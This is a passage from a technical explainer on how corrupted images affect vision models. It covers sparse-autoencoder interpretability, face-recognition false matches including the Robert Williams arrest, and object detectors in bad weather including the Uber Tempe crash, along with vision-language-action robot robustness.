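z = ReLU(W_e(h − b))

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then reconstructs h as W_d z + b. The training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the size of z, so that only a few entries are active for any input. (Some versions simply keep the largest few.) Zaigrajew and colleagues used lists 32 times as long as the embedding, with at most 64 active entries. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one concept, and setting it to zero removes only that concept.

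Researchers usually infer what an entry represents from the patches where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show that this can mislead in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. Attention moves information between patches, so by the later layers a patch's vector may describe another part of the image. In CLIP ViT-L/14, they found an entry that was most active on a patch of bare floor. They traced the activation back to the input and found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the image. They named the entry "Despair" because it responded when pills appeared together with a frowning face.

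They tested such explanations by starting with a blank image and adding patches of the original in order of importance. The patches that their tracing method ranked highest restored the activation much faster than the patches where the entry had been most active. They also inspected the first 100 entries in each layer and found that activity in the wrong place was rare in early layers but reached about 14% at layer 22. Covering the floor in that picture would probably not have stopped the entry from responding.

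Even without this problem, it is hard to tell whether the entries match concepts that people use. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) gave a language model captions of image patches with their activations, asked it to describe what an entry represents, and measured how well the description predicted activations in other pictures. These scores did not correlate with the usual quality measures, such as reconstruction error, and those measures did not correlate with one another.

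### Suppressing distractors

*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026) tested whether such edits help in practice. The detector, PatchCore, looks for faults in products. It stores patch features from pictures of normal products and scores each new patch by its distance to the nearest stored one. A scratch raises the score, but so does glare on an undamaged can.

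They used DINOv3 as the extractor and trained a sparse autoencoder with 64 entries on the differences between each patch and its nearest normal one. A multimodal language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examined the patches where each entry was most active and labelled the entry as an anomaly, a distractor or uncertain. They then set the distractors to zero, multiplied the anomalies by up to 5, and rescored the patches. The table shows how often a randomly chosen faulty product scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 50%.

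| Test pictures | Original (%) | Random entries suppressed (%) | Distractors suppressed (%) | Both edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 product categories | 87.2 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| The same, with added noise, blur and so on | 80.7 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| RobustAD, 3 categories | 87.5 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| RobustAD, new lighting, pose or background | 60.7 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 66.0 |

Suppressing distractors helped a little on most pictures and apparently more under real changes in conditions. But about three quarters of the 4.3-point gain in the last row comes from one category, circuit boards, where the score rose from 39.4% to 49.0%. The original detector ranked normal boards as more suspicious than faulty ones, and the repaired one does about as well as guessing. The other two categories gained less than 2 points each. The method also needs examples of faulty products, which PatchCore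 does not.

The language model's labels depend on where each entry is most active, so they could be wrong for the reason Han and colleagues give. De Santis and colleagues therefore also edited the entries one at a time. Suppressing an entry labelled as an anomaly lowered the scores of faulty products more, on average, than those of normal ones, while suppressing a distractor affected both about equally. This supports the labels as a group, even if some individual descriptions are wrong.

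## Blurred faces and false matches

The head of a face recognition system has no trained weights. It computes the cosine similarity between two face embeddings, usually scaled to length one, and either compares the similarity with a threshold or uses it to rank many photographs. When such a system leads to the wrong person, the embedding may be poor, the threshold may be too low, the right person may be missing from the database, or someone may have picked the wrong face from the ranked list.

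### Comparing two faces and searching for one

In verification, or one-to-one matching, the system decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In identification, or one-to-many matching, it compares a photograph of an unknown person, the probe, with a gallery of photographs of known people. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, defines the errors for each task. In verification, the system makes a false match when it pairs photographs of different people, and a missed match when it fails to pair two photographs of the same person. In identification, it can name the wrong person or fail to name someone who is in the gallery.

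A higher threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Suppose two strangers score above the threshold once in a million comparisons. That rate is negligible at a passport gate, but a search makes a comparison for every person in the gallery. If p is the false match rate, the chance that none of N strangers matches is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)^N

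which is about pN as long as pN is small.

| People in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match, for p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% |

The gallery size in the last row is realistic. NIST, the US standards institute, tests face recognition algorithms, and its largest gallery of mugshots holds 12 million people, according to a press release from the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026). Neurotechnology, another vendor, explains in *FRVT 1:N Identification* that in one experiment NIST sets the threshold so that only 0.3% of searches for people outside the gallery return anyone. With 12 million people, this requires a false match rate of about one in 4 billion.

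NIST (2022) uses a more detailed formula, with a separate false match rate for every combination of age, sex and country of birth. Suppose a gallery holds 10,000 people, and 1,000 of them belong to the same group as the person in the probe. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the group and 1 in a million outside it, the expected number of false matches is 0.010 from the group and 0.009 from everyone else, so a tenth of the gallery accounts for more than half of the expected false matches. NIST adds that not all algorithms follow the formula, and that for some the error rate does not grow in proportion to the size of the gallery.

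### Where unrecognisable faces end up

Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, found that blurred pictures of very different people gather in one place in feature space. One might have expected each blurred face to land somewhere between the people it could belong to, which would keep these pictures far apart.

Researchers took 10,000 faces from a training set and damaged 10% of them with blur, low resolution, rotation, distortion or covered regions. They then computed embeddings for all the faces and used a clustering algorithm to group those that were close together. Most groups corresponded to one person, but by far the largest contained unrecognisable faces of many people. The same thing happened with naturally poor-quality face images that a face detector had found in everyday photographs.

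The cluster mixes dark, blurred and partly covered faces, so visual similarity can't fully explain it. Degraded ImageNet photographs, by contrast, usually group by type of damage. Deng and colleagues suspect that the cluster arises because recognising faces depends on fine distinctions. They found similar clusters in networks that recognise pedestrians and clothes. In ten training runs, the cluster appeared early, even though the training faces were mostly recognisable.

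In a toy example with three-entry embeddings, Anna's clear photograph gives (1, 0, 0), Beth's gives (0, 1, 0), and the unrecognisable cluster lies at (0, 0, 1). Heavy blur moves Anna to (0.28, 0, 0.96) and Beth to (0, 0.28, 0.96). The threshold for a match is 0.5.

| Pair | Similarity | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Anna, clear Beth | 0 | different | yes |
| Blurred Anna, blurred Beth | 0.92 | same | no |
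| Clear Anna, blurred Anna | 0.28 | different | no |
| Clear Beth, blurred Anna | 0 | different | yes |

The features of blurred faces cluster together, so two strangers can match because both pictures are blurred, and a blurred picture of someone can fail to match a clear picture of the same person. Deng and colleagues use this clustering to explain both errors, which earlier researchers had reported. But it doesn't explain why a blurred face would match a stranger's clear photograph, and police searches usually compare a poor probe image with fairly clear gallery photographs.

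In *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of cluster among very small face images. They trained their extractor to push hard-to-recognize faces away from it.

### Refusing to compare

Deng and colleagues turned the cluster into a score that needs no further training. If u is the cluster's average embedding, scaled to length one, then a face with embedding f has the recognisability score

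e = 1 − u·f

In the toy example, the clear faces score 1 and the blurred ones 0.04. The system returns "unsure" if either face scores below 0.60, a cut-off that Deng and colleagues chose using a separate set of small faces.

They tested the score on pairs of single pictures from IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames of celebrities, and counted every "unsure" as "different". The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the system missed, and includes SER-FIQ, an earlier quality score, at its best cut-off.

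| False match rate | No score (%) | SER-FIQ (%) | Distance from the cluster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17.5 | 11.6 | 11.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45.4 | 20.2 | 18.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 69.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 |

Refusing to match some pairs can reduce the number of missed matches because it allows a lower threshold. Suppose the only pairs of strangers that score above 0.5 are blurred faces, and some of these reach 0.9. To exclude them all, the threshold has to be above 0.9, which also rejects many pairs of clear images of the same person. If the system refuses to match blurred faces, a threshold of 0.5 is enough. The system loses any correct matches between blurred faces but gains many more between clear ones.

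At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, using the score to refuse poor pictures removes 58% of the missed matches. At 1 in 1,000 it removes only about 6%, because the threshold there is already low. SER-FIQ achieves most of the same gain, so the results mainly support refusing poor pictures and are weaker evidence about the best way to find them. On YouTube Faces, where 99% of the frames scored above 0.8, a related method that gives clearer frames more weight raised accuracy from 96.62% to 96.64%.

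That method is for sets of pictures of one person, such as the frames of a video. Systems usually average all the embeddings, which lets blurred frames pull the average towards the cluster. When Deng and colleagues weighted each embedding by the square of its score, missed matches at 1 in 100,000 fell by 11% to 45%, depending on the network.

They also tried removing the direction u from each embedding, as in the CLIP edits described earlier, and rescaling the result to length one. In the toy example, the removal turns blurred Anna into (0.28, 0, 0), and rescaling gives (1, 0, 0), a perfect match for clear Anna. On one network, plain averaging missed 11.4% of the matches, averaging after the removal missed 6.4%, and weighting missed 6.3%. The embeddings evidently held more identity information than plain averaging could use. The benefit probably depends on having some good frames, since rescaling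 a vector close to zero also magnifies any noise left in it.

### The length of the embedding

Before a system scales an embedding to length one, the embedding's length may also carry information about picture quality. *MagFace* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduces a training loss and proves that, under this loss, embeddings are longer for faces the network is more likely to recognise. The proof doesn't guarantee that this order holds for kinds of damage that the training pictures didn't include.

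*AdaFace* (2022) relies on a correlation that appears even without such a loss. Face extractors usually train with a temporary head that classifies the people in the training set, and the loss requires the correct person's score to exceed the others by a margin. In networks trained this way, the length of the vector rose with image quality, as measured by an automatic score called BRISQUE. AdaFace uses this length to adjust how much difficult pictures count in training. *FunFace* (2026) explains that AdaFace applies the margin to the angle between embeddings for short vectors and to the cosine for vectors of medium length.

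BRISQUE rates the quality of the picture, not how useful the face is for recognition. A sharp photograph of someone in sunglasses and a scarf may have excellent image quality and still be nearly useless for identifying them. *Local and Global Feature Attention Fusion Network for Face Recognition* (2024) similarly objects that AdaFace tested the feature vector's length only against image quality, and it also measures how that length changes when parts of a face are missing or distorted.

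Corruption can also lengthen a feature vector instead of shortening it, as impulse noise did in the age-estimating network described earlier. A face system that treats long vectors as reliable might accept such a picture.

Even a perfect quality score could not prevent every false match, because it rates one photograph at a time. If two strangers look alike and their photographs are both sharp, both photographs get high scores, and the system can still match them.

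### What blur does to a search

Blur seems to cause missed matches far more often than false matches when a system uses a fixed threshold. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) reports an experiment with synthetic faces altered to resemble police images. Blur and low resolution had the largest effect on missed matches. The highest rate of false matches was about a twentieth of the highest rate of missed matches. False matches were most common when images were near their original quality, probably because clear images raise the scores of both true and false matches. However, low contrast and excessive brightness could also produce many false matches.

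*Peepers & Pixels*, however, warns that heavy blur or very low resolution can increase false positives in a search. The two findings may be compatible, because *Peepers & Pixels* counts a false positive when an examiner selects the wrong person from a list. In this invented example, the list always contains someone:

| Probe | Similarity to the right person | Similarity to the closest stranger | Result with a threshold of 0.5 | First on a ranked list |
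|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.80 | 0.45 | right person | right person |
| Blurred | 0.35 | 0.38 | nobody | stranger |
| Clear, but the person isn't in the gallery | – | 0.45 | nobody | stranger |

The system misses the blurred probe's match if it applies a threshold, and otherwise ranks a stranger first. The last row shows that even with a clear probe and a good extractor, the system ranks a stranger first if the gallery doesn't include the right person.

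NIST tests face searches for investigations with the score threshold at zero, and for identification with the threshold above zero. NIST (2019) listed poor image quality, ageing and facial injury as the main causes of the remaining errors. For at least 5% of images, the search often ranked the right person first, but the score was too low to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a human had to decide.

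Algorithms have improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security reports over 40% fewer identification errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry made. NIST has added harder pictures, including profile mugshots and lower-quality webcam photographs, as ID Tech Wire reported in 2024. But gains on mugshots and border photographs are weak evidence of improvement on stills from a shop's security camera.

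In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) try to detect when the right person isn't in the gallery. They use the fact that galleries often hold several photographs of the same person. If the top result is correct, that person's other photographs should rank high too, but if it is a chance resemblance, they will probably be scattered down the list. They trained a classifier on these ranks and report that it works with four matchers, including on probes degraded by blur, low resolution, air turbulence or sunglasses.

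*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) also proposes a replacement for a simple score threshold for this purpose. Its tests used nine galleries, with probe images at four quality levels. At the lowest level, the eyes were about five pixels apart. Probe quality affected performance far more than the gallery's make-up did.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

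In October 2018, someone stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police arrested Robert Williams for the theft in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), he sued the city, and the case produced an unusually detailed account of a face search.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the probe, a still from a security camera, as dark and low-resolution. The thief was facing away from the camera, and a baseball cap hid part of his face. These are the plaintiff's allegations, but the complaint also quotes Detroit's police chief at the time calling the image "blurry".

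The ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023) contains the testimony of the Michigan State Police examiner who ran the search. Coulson judged the still suitable and cropped it but made no other changes. Two algorithms, from NEC and Rank One, searched a state database of driver's licence photographs, mugshots and a few other pictures. Each returned 243 candidates, while a search of the FBI's database returned none.

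Williams was ninth on Rank One's list. Coulson knew that he wasn't on NEC's list but didn't act on that. She testified that she doesn't look at the similarity scores, which appeared directly below the photographs. She compared faces by eye and chose Williams for the shape of his nose, his lips, his facial hair and other features. For a poor probe she normally examines about 150 candidates, but she couldn't remember how many she had examined this time. A colleague reviewed and approved her choice but received only the final report, not the two lists.

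Rank One's algorithm ranked Williams's photograph ninth in similarity to the thief, and Coulson picked it. The complaint nevertheless attributes the identification to the computer. Coulson's report stated that it was not a positive identification or grounds for an arrest.

According to the complaint, the photograph on the list came from an expired licence, and Williams's newer licence photograph did not come up as a likely match. Coulson hadn't checked whether the licence was current. By the reasoning of Bhatta and colleagues, the newer photograph's absence was a reason to doubt the match, although a change in Williams's appearance could also explain the absence.

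None of this shows that corrupted features caused the error. The testimony and the complaint don't include the embeddings or the scores, and they don't establish whether the thief's photograph was in the database. If it was among the 243 candidates, the examiner passed over it. If it was in the database but ranked too low to make the list, poor features are a likely cause. If it wasn't in the database, even perfect features could have produced only a list of other people, and the system or the examiner should have returned no lead. The cluster of unrecognisable faces is also a poor explanation, because it accounts for matches between two bad pictures, and one of these was a licence photograph.

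People made the later decisions. The complaint alleges that a detective showed a six-photo line-up including Williams to a security consultant who had never seen the thief in person. She had watched the footage, knew that a face search had produced a match, and had a still from the video beside her. She picked Williams, and the detective requested a warrant without disclosing that she wasn't an eyewitness. In *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant*, Tarrant (2023), an expert hired by Williams's lawyers, blames the arrest on missing policies, poor training and inadequate investigation. The prosecutor later apologised and, according to Good Morning America, said that her office had dismissed the case on its own motion.

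A line-up does little to confirm a face search, even with a real eyewitness, because the search has already selected someone who resembles the culprit. One of Williams's lawyers makes this argument in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), and an experiment now supports it. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta and Bowyer (2026) built line-ups around the top-ranked wrong person from galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 photographs. With larger galleries, witnesses were more likely to identify the wrong person and were more confident when they did. A larger gallery tends to contain a closer look-alike, who can mislead the witness as well as the algorithm.

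Detroit settled the case in 2024. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, the settlement bars police from holding line-ups based solely on face-search leads and requires examiners to disclose whatever made a search less reliable.

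## Detectors and robots in bad conditions

A detector has to find the objects in a picture as well as name them, so corruption can harm it in more ways than it harms a classifier. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) show a picture of a dragon that their detector labels a bird. When they add snow to the picture, the detector doesn't find the dragon at all.

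### From feature maps to boxes

The detector in that example is Faster R-CNN. Like the Mask R-CNN of the first section, it proposes rectangles and passes them to a class head and a box head, but it doesn't outline the objects' shapes. The class head computes a logit for each object class and one for "background".

A feature pyramid network, placed between the extractor and the proposals, combines feature maps of several sizes. In the coarsest map, neighbouring values are 32 pixels apart in the picture, so a distant pedestrian may be smaller than the gap between two values. The finer maps locate objects more precisely, but their features are simpler. The network enlarges each coarse map and adds it to the next finer one.

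After the heads have run, the detector discards boxes whose class probability is below a threshold. If several boxes of the same class overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest probability.

One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, skip region proposals and predict classes and boxes at every position in the feature maps. DETR uses a transformer that outputs a fixed number of candidate boxes, many of which it labels "no object".

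Both heads depend on the same maps, and the pyramid network passes damage in a coarse map on to all the finer ones. The effect on the detector's output depends on how the features change. In the following invented example, the detector examines a rectangle that contains a bus. The first two features are the logits for "bus" and "truck", and "background" always has a logit of 1. Each unit of the third feature moves the box 20 pixels sideways, and 0 is the correct position. The bus is 100 pixels wide, and the threshold is 50%. Overlap is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area they cover together.

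| Damage | Features | Top object class | Probability | Overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1.5, 0) | bus | 74% | 1.00 | correct |
| All features fade to a quarter | (0.75, 0.375, 0) | bus | 34% | – | missed object |
| First two features move | (2, 2.5, 0) | truck | 55% | 1.00 | wrong class |
| Third feature moves | (3, 1.5, 2) | bus | 74% | 0.43 | misplaced box |

Faded features lead to a missed object here because its bias gives "background" the highest score. This is probably common in real detectors too. Most of the rectangles they train on contain no object, so "background" is the best guess when the features carry no evidence.

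### Counting the errors apart

The usual score for detectors, mean average precision (mAP), mixes all these errors together. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box by at least 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the resulting curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. (Some benchmarks also average over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95.)

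Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, divide the errors into six types.

| Error | Class | Overlap with a true box |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | wrong | at least 0.5 |
| Localisation | right | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Both | wrong | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Duplicate | right | at least 0.5, but a more confident detection already matched the object |
| Background | any | below 0.1 |
| Missed object | – | no detection, not even one with the wrong class or a misplaced box |

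How much each type of detection error matters depends on the job. Bolya and colleagues point out that a doctor can correct a tumour's outline by hand as long as the detector finds the tumour, but a robot that gets an object's position slightly wrong may fail to grasp it.

To measure how much each type of error matters, TIDE corrects all errors of that type, recalculates the average precision, and records the gain. It then restores the errors before it corrects the next type. Earlier tools left each correction in place, which exaggerated the importance of whichever type came last. For example, a detector might make 100 detections, of which 50 are correct, 25 have the wrong class and 25 are on empty background. Removing either group of errors first raises precision from 50% to 67%, and then removing the other raises it to 100%. The second group therefore seems twice as important, although both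 are the same size.

TIDE uses only the detector's output, and an error's type doesn't reliably identify the head that caused it. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) looked inside detectors and found that the errors TIDE labels as localisation errors come mainly from the classification part. This could happen if the box head produces one well-placed box and one misplaced box for the same bus, and the class head scores the misplaced one higher, so the detector outputs it.

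### Simulated damage to street scenes

Michaelis and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to three detection datasets. Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its score on clean images for PASCAL VOC, which has fairly simple pictures, 50% for COCO, and 33% for Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects.

They also compared detectors with different extractors and heads, and the table gives their average precision on COCO. The Cascade detectors correct their boxes in several rounds, and ResNeXt-101 is the largest extractor they paired with Faster R-CNN.

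| Detector | Extractor | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 54.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2 |

The best extractor added 5.0 points on clean pictures and 5.2 on corrupted ones. The more elaborate heads added as much as 4.9 points on clean pictures but only 2.5 on corrupted ones. Faster R-CNN with ResNeXt-101 and Cascade Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 score almost the same on clean pictures but differ by 2.7 points on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a better head can't extract more information once the features are too damaged. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because nobody trained the new heads on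 corrupted features.

How much a corruption changed the pixels did not reliably predict how much it harmed detection. Detectors performed better with fog and brightness changes, which alter the whole image but leave local structure intact, than with impulse noise, which changes only a few pixels.

Training on a mixture of ordinary and stylised pictures raised the score on corrupted images from 18.2 to 20.4 on COCO and from 12.2 to 17.2 on Cityscapes. Scores on clean images fell slightly, by 1.7 points on COCO and 0.1 points on Cityscapes.

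### Real fog, rain, snow and darkness

Real weather is harder to study because there are few labelled pictures of it. The Foggy Driving dataset, for example, has only 101 photographs, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. It scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. A detector trained on daytime pictures scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. The rain score may overstate how well the detector handles rain, since many of the "rainy" pictures show only wet roads.

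Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with five newer detectors in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained the detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in bad conditions. The table gives each detector's mAP in clear weather and the percentage of it lost on ACDC.

| Detector | Clear score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
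|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 57.5 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 52.8 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 53.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 50.4 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3.0 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 62.9 |

Darkness did by far the most harm. But the clear pictures and the bad-weather pictures come from different collections, so differences in streets, cameras and vehicles may account for some of the loss. Within one collection, BDD100K, Michaelis and colleagues found a loss of only 28% at night, although they used a different detector and a stricter score. DETR's result is weak evidence about transformers in general, because DETR already performed poorly in clear weather.

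Fog appears harmless partly because the score is an average over four classes. In fog, the detectors' score on people fell by 9% to 13%, while their score on buses rose. The fog pictures contain only 23 buses, so that rise could easily be due to chance.

Mahin and colleagues didn't sort the errors into TIDE's types, but their precision and recall figures give some indication of which errors grew. These are YOLO11m's results for people.

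| Condition | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75.3 | 55.2 |
| Fog | 72.4 | 45.4 |
| Rain | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Snow | 81.1 | 47.3 |
| Night | 73.9 | 36.2 |

Recall fell in every condition, while precision hardly changed or rose. For this detector, bad conditions mainly meant that more people went without a correct detection, but when it reported a person, it was right about as often as before.

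For trucks, however, YOLO11m found 5 of 22 at night, and only about one in eight of its "truck" detections was correct, compared with two in three in clear weather. The false detections could be buses misclassified as trucks, badly placed boxes or patches of empty road. These errors have different causes, and only counting them by type would show how common each one is.

Precision can also drop because the pictures contain fewer objects. Faster R-CNN's precision for cars fell from 48% on the clear test pictures, which have about 11 cars each, to 18% on ACDC's night pictures, which have about 4. The published figures imply that false detections rose only from about 10 per picture to about 13, so most of the fall in precision came from having fewer cars to find.

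The YOLO detectors' confidence still closely matched their accuracy at night, with an average gap below 0.03. This offers little protection against missed objects, because the measure covers only the boxes that a detector outputs and leaves out any person it fails to detect.

### Lower thresholds and better extractors

Some missed objects may score just below the confidence threshold. In the invented example, the faded bus had a 34% probability of being a bus, while a rectangle whose features are all zero would have a 21% probability. Lowering the threshold to 30% would recover the bus without retraining. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* examines this idea, with a separate threshold for each kind of weather and a limit on the expected share of missed objects. A lower threshold also produces more false detections, and if fog erases the bus from the features, no threshold can separate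 it from empty road.

It is still unclear whether freezing a strong pretrained extractor helps in bad weather. Neither Michaelis and colleagues nor Mahin and colleagues compared frozen extractors with fine-tuned ones. The evidence for freezing is indirect. Better extractors helped detectors on corrupted images, and DINOv3, which works well in detection when frozen, also does well on ImageNet-C.

Another result from Michaelis and colleagues suggests why freezing might matter. They took extractors pretrained on a mixture of ordinary and stylised ImageNet photographs, then trained the detectors on ordinary pictures. On COCO, this raised the score on corrupted images by only 0.5 points over ordinary pretraining, compared with 2.2 points when the detector itself trained on stylised pictures. Perhaps the later training on ordinary pictures undid some of the extractor's robustness, which freezing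 the extractor would have prevented. The rest of the detector may also have needed to train on stylised pictures.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the automated driving system's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

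| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
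| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision imminent |

The system detected the woman early and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object.

Suppose, for example, that an object is 6 metres to the side of the car's path, and a tenth of a second later it is 5.86 metres away. The two positions give a speed of 1.4 metres per second, so the object will reach the car's path in about four seconds. If the object's label changes in between, the system has only the second position and can't calculate a speed. In that situation, Uber's system predicted that the object would stay where it was.

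Keeping a label for longer didn't produce the right prediction either. The system treated vehicles and bicycles in a lane as travelling along it, so after two consistent readings it predicted that she would continue up the left lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". Even for pedestrians, it didn't include crossing the road as a possible goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere from a pedestrian's speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

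When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision already required harder braking than its design allowed. It suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the car still could not avoid the collision within the braking limit, and the design ruled out braking hard just to make a crash less severe. The system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, that emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

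The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

After the crash, Uber made the system keep an object's previous positions when its label changes, account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake in an emergency without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the newer software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. The simulation included several changes at once, so it doesn't show which of them was enough.

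NTSB's report doesn't show what the features were. Radar produced the first label in the log, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, produced the rest. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system combined lidar, radar and camera data to classify objects, with rules that favoured some tracking methods and more recent observations. The changing labels could therefore have come from poor features, a poor classifier or the rules for combining sensors. Darkness isn't an obvious explanation, because lidar supplies its own light. The part of the failure that NTSB documents came after classification, in software that handled label changes badly.

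### How a robot arm picks a named object

Robot arms that follow written instructions often use a vision-language-action model. An extractor turns each camera image into patch vectors, and the model also turns the words of the instruction into vectors. A transformer combines them through attention, which can give more influence to the patches that show the tomato sauce when the instruction is "pick up the tomato sauce". The action head turns the result into a movement, typically seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. Some heads choose each number from a list of possible values, much as a language model chooses words, and others use diffusion. The robot moves, takes new images and repeats the process.

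A model's success rate counts picking up the wrong can and knocking over the right one equally as failures. The table describes how one could tell them apart when the instruction is to pick up the tomato sauce.

| What the arm does | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Reaches for the soup in poor light, but for the sauce in good light | visual features or how the model uses them |
| Reaches for the soup whatever the instruction | ignored instruction |
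| Reaches for the place where the sauce usually stands | memorised position |
| Reaches for the sauce and closes the gripper beside it | location or movement |

### Changed cameras, light and layouts

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They changed one thing at a time, such as the main camera's position, the lighting, the table and room textures, or the object layout. According to *DIVA* (2026), LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered tasks, and models may train only on the standard demonstrations. The table gives success rates for some of the models, in per cent.

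| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Fei and colleagues found that a second camera on the robot's wrist accounts for much of the models' resistance to changes in light. OpenVLA-OFT lost 27 points under changed light without the wrist camera and 11 with it. When they blacked out the main camera and kept the wrist camera, three models succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. With every camera blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

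Moving the main camera did more harm than changing the light, although the picture stays sharp and the objects remain easy to recognise. The move changes how positions in the picture correspond to positions on the table. Suppose an arm has learned to reach 10 centimetres to the left when a can appears in the middle of the picture. If someone turns the camera, the can appears elsewhere in the picture, and the arm may reach for an empty spot or a neighbouring object. The mistake could look like misidentification even if the features represent the can well.

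*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) provides some evidence that the head contributes to this problem. Most action heads express movements in fixed coordinates, so the same grasp requires different numbers in different places. The paper's head sets local coordinates based on the camera images. Its largest improvements came when the camera or the robot's starting position changed. It succeeded in 69.7% of tasks with a moved camera, 98.3% with changed light and 82.1% with changed layouts.

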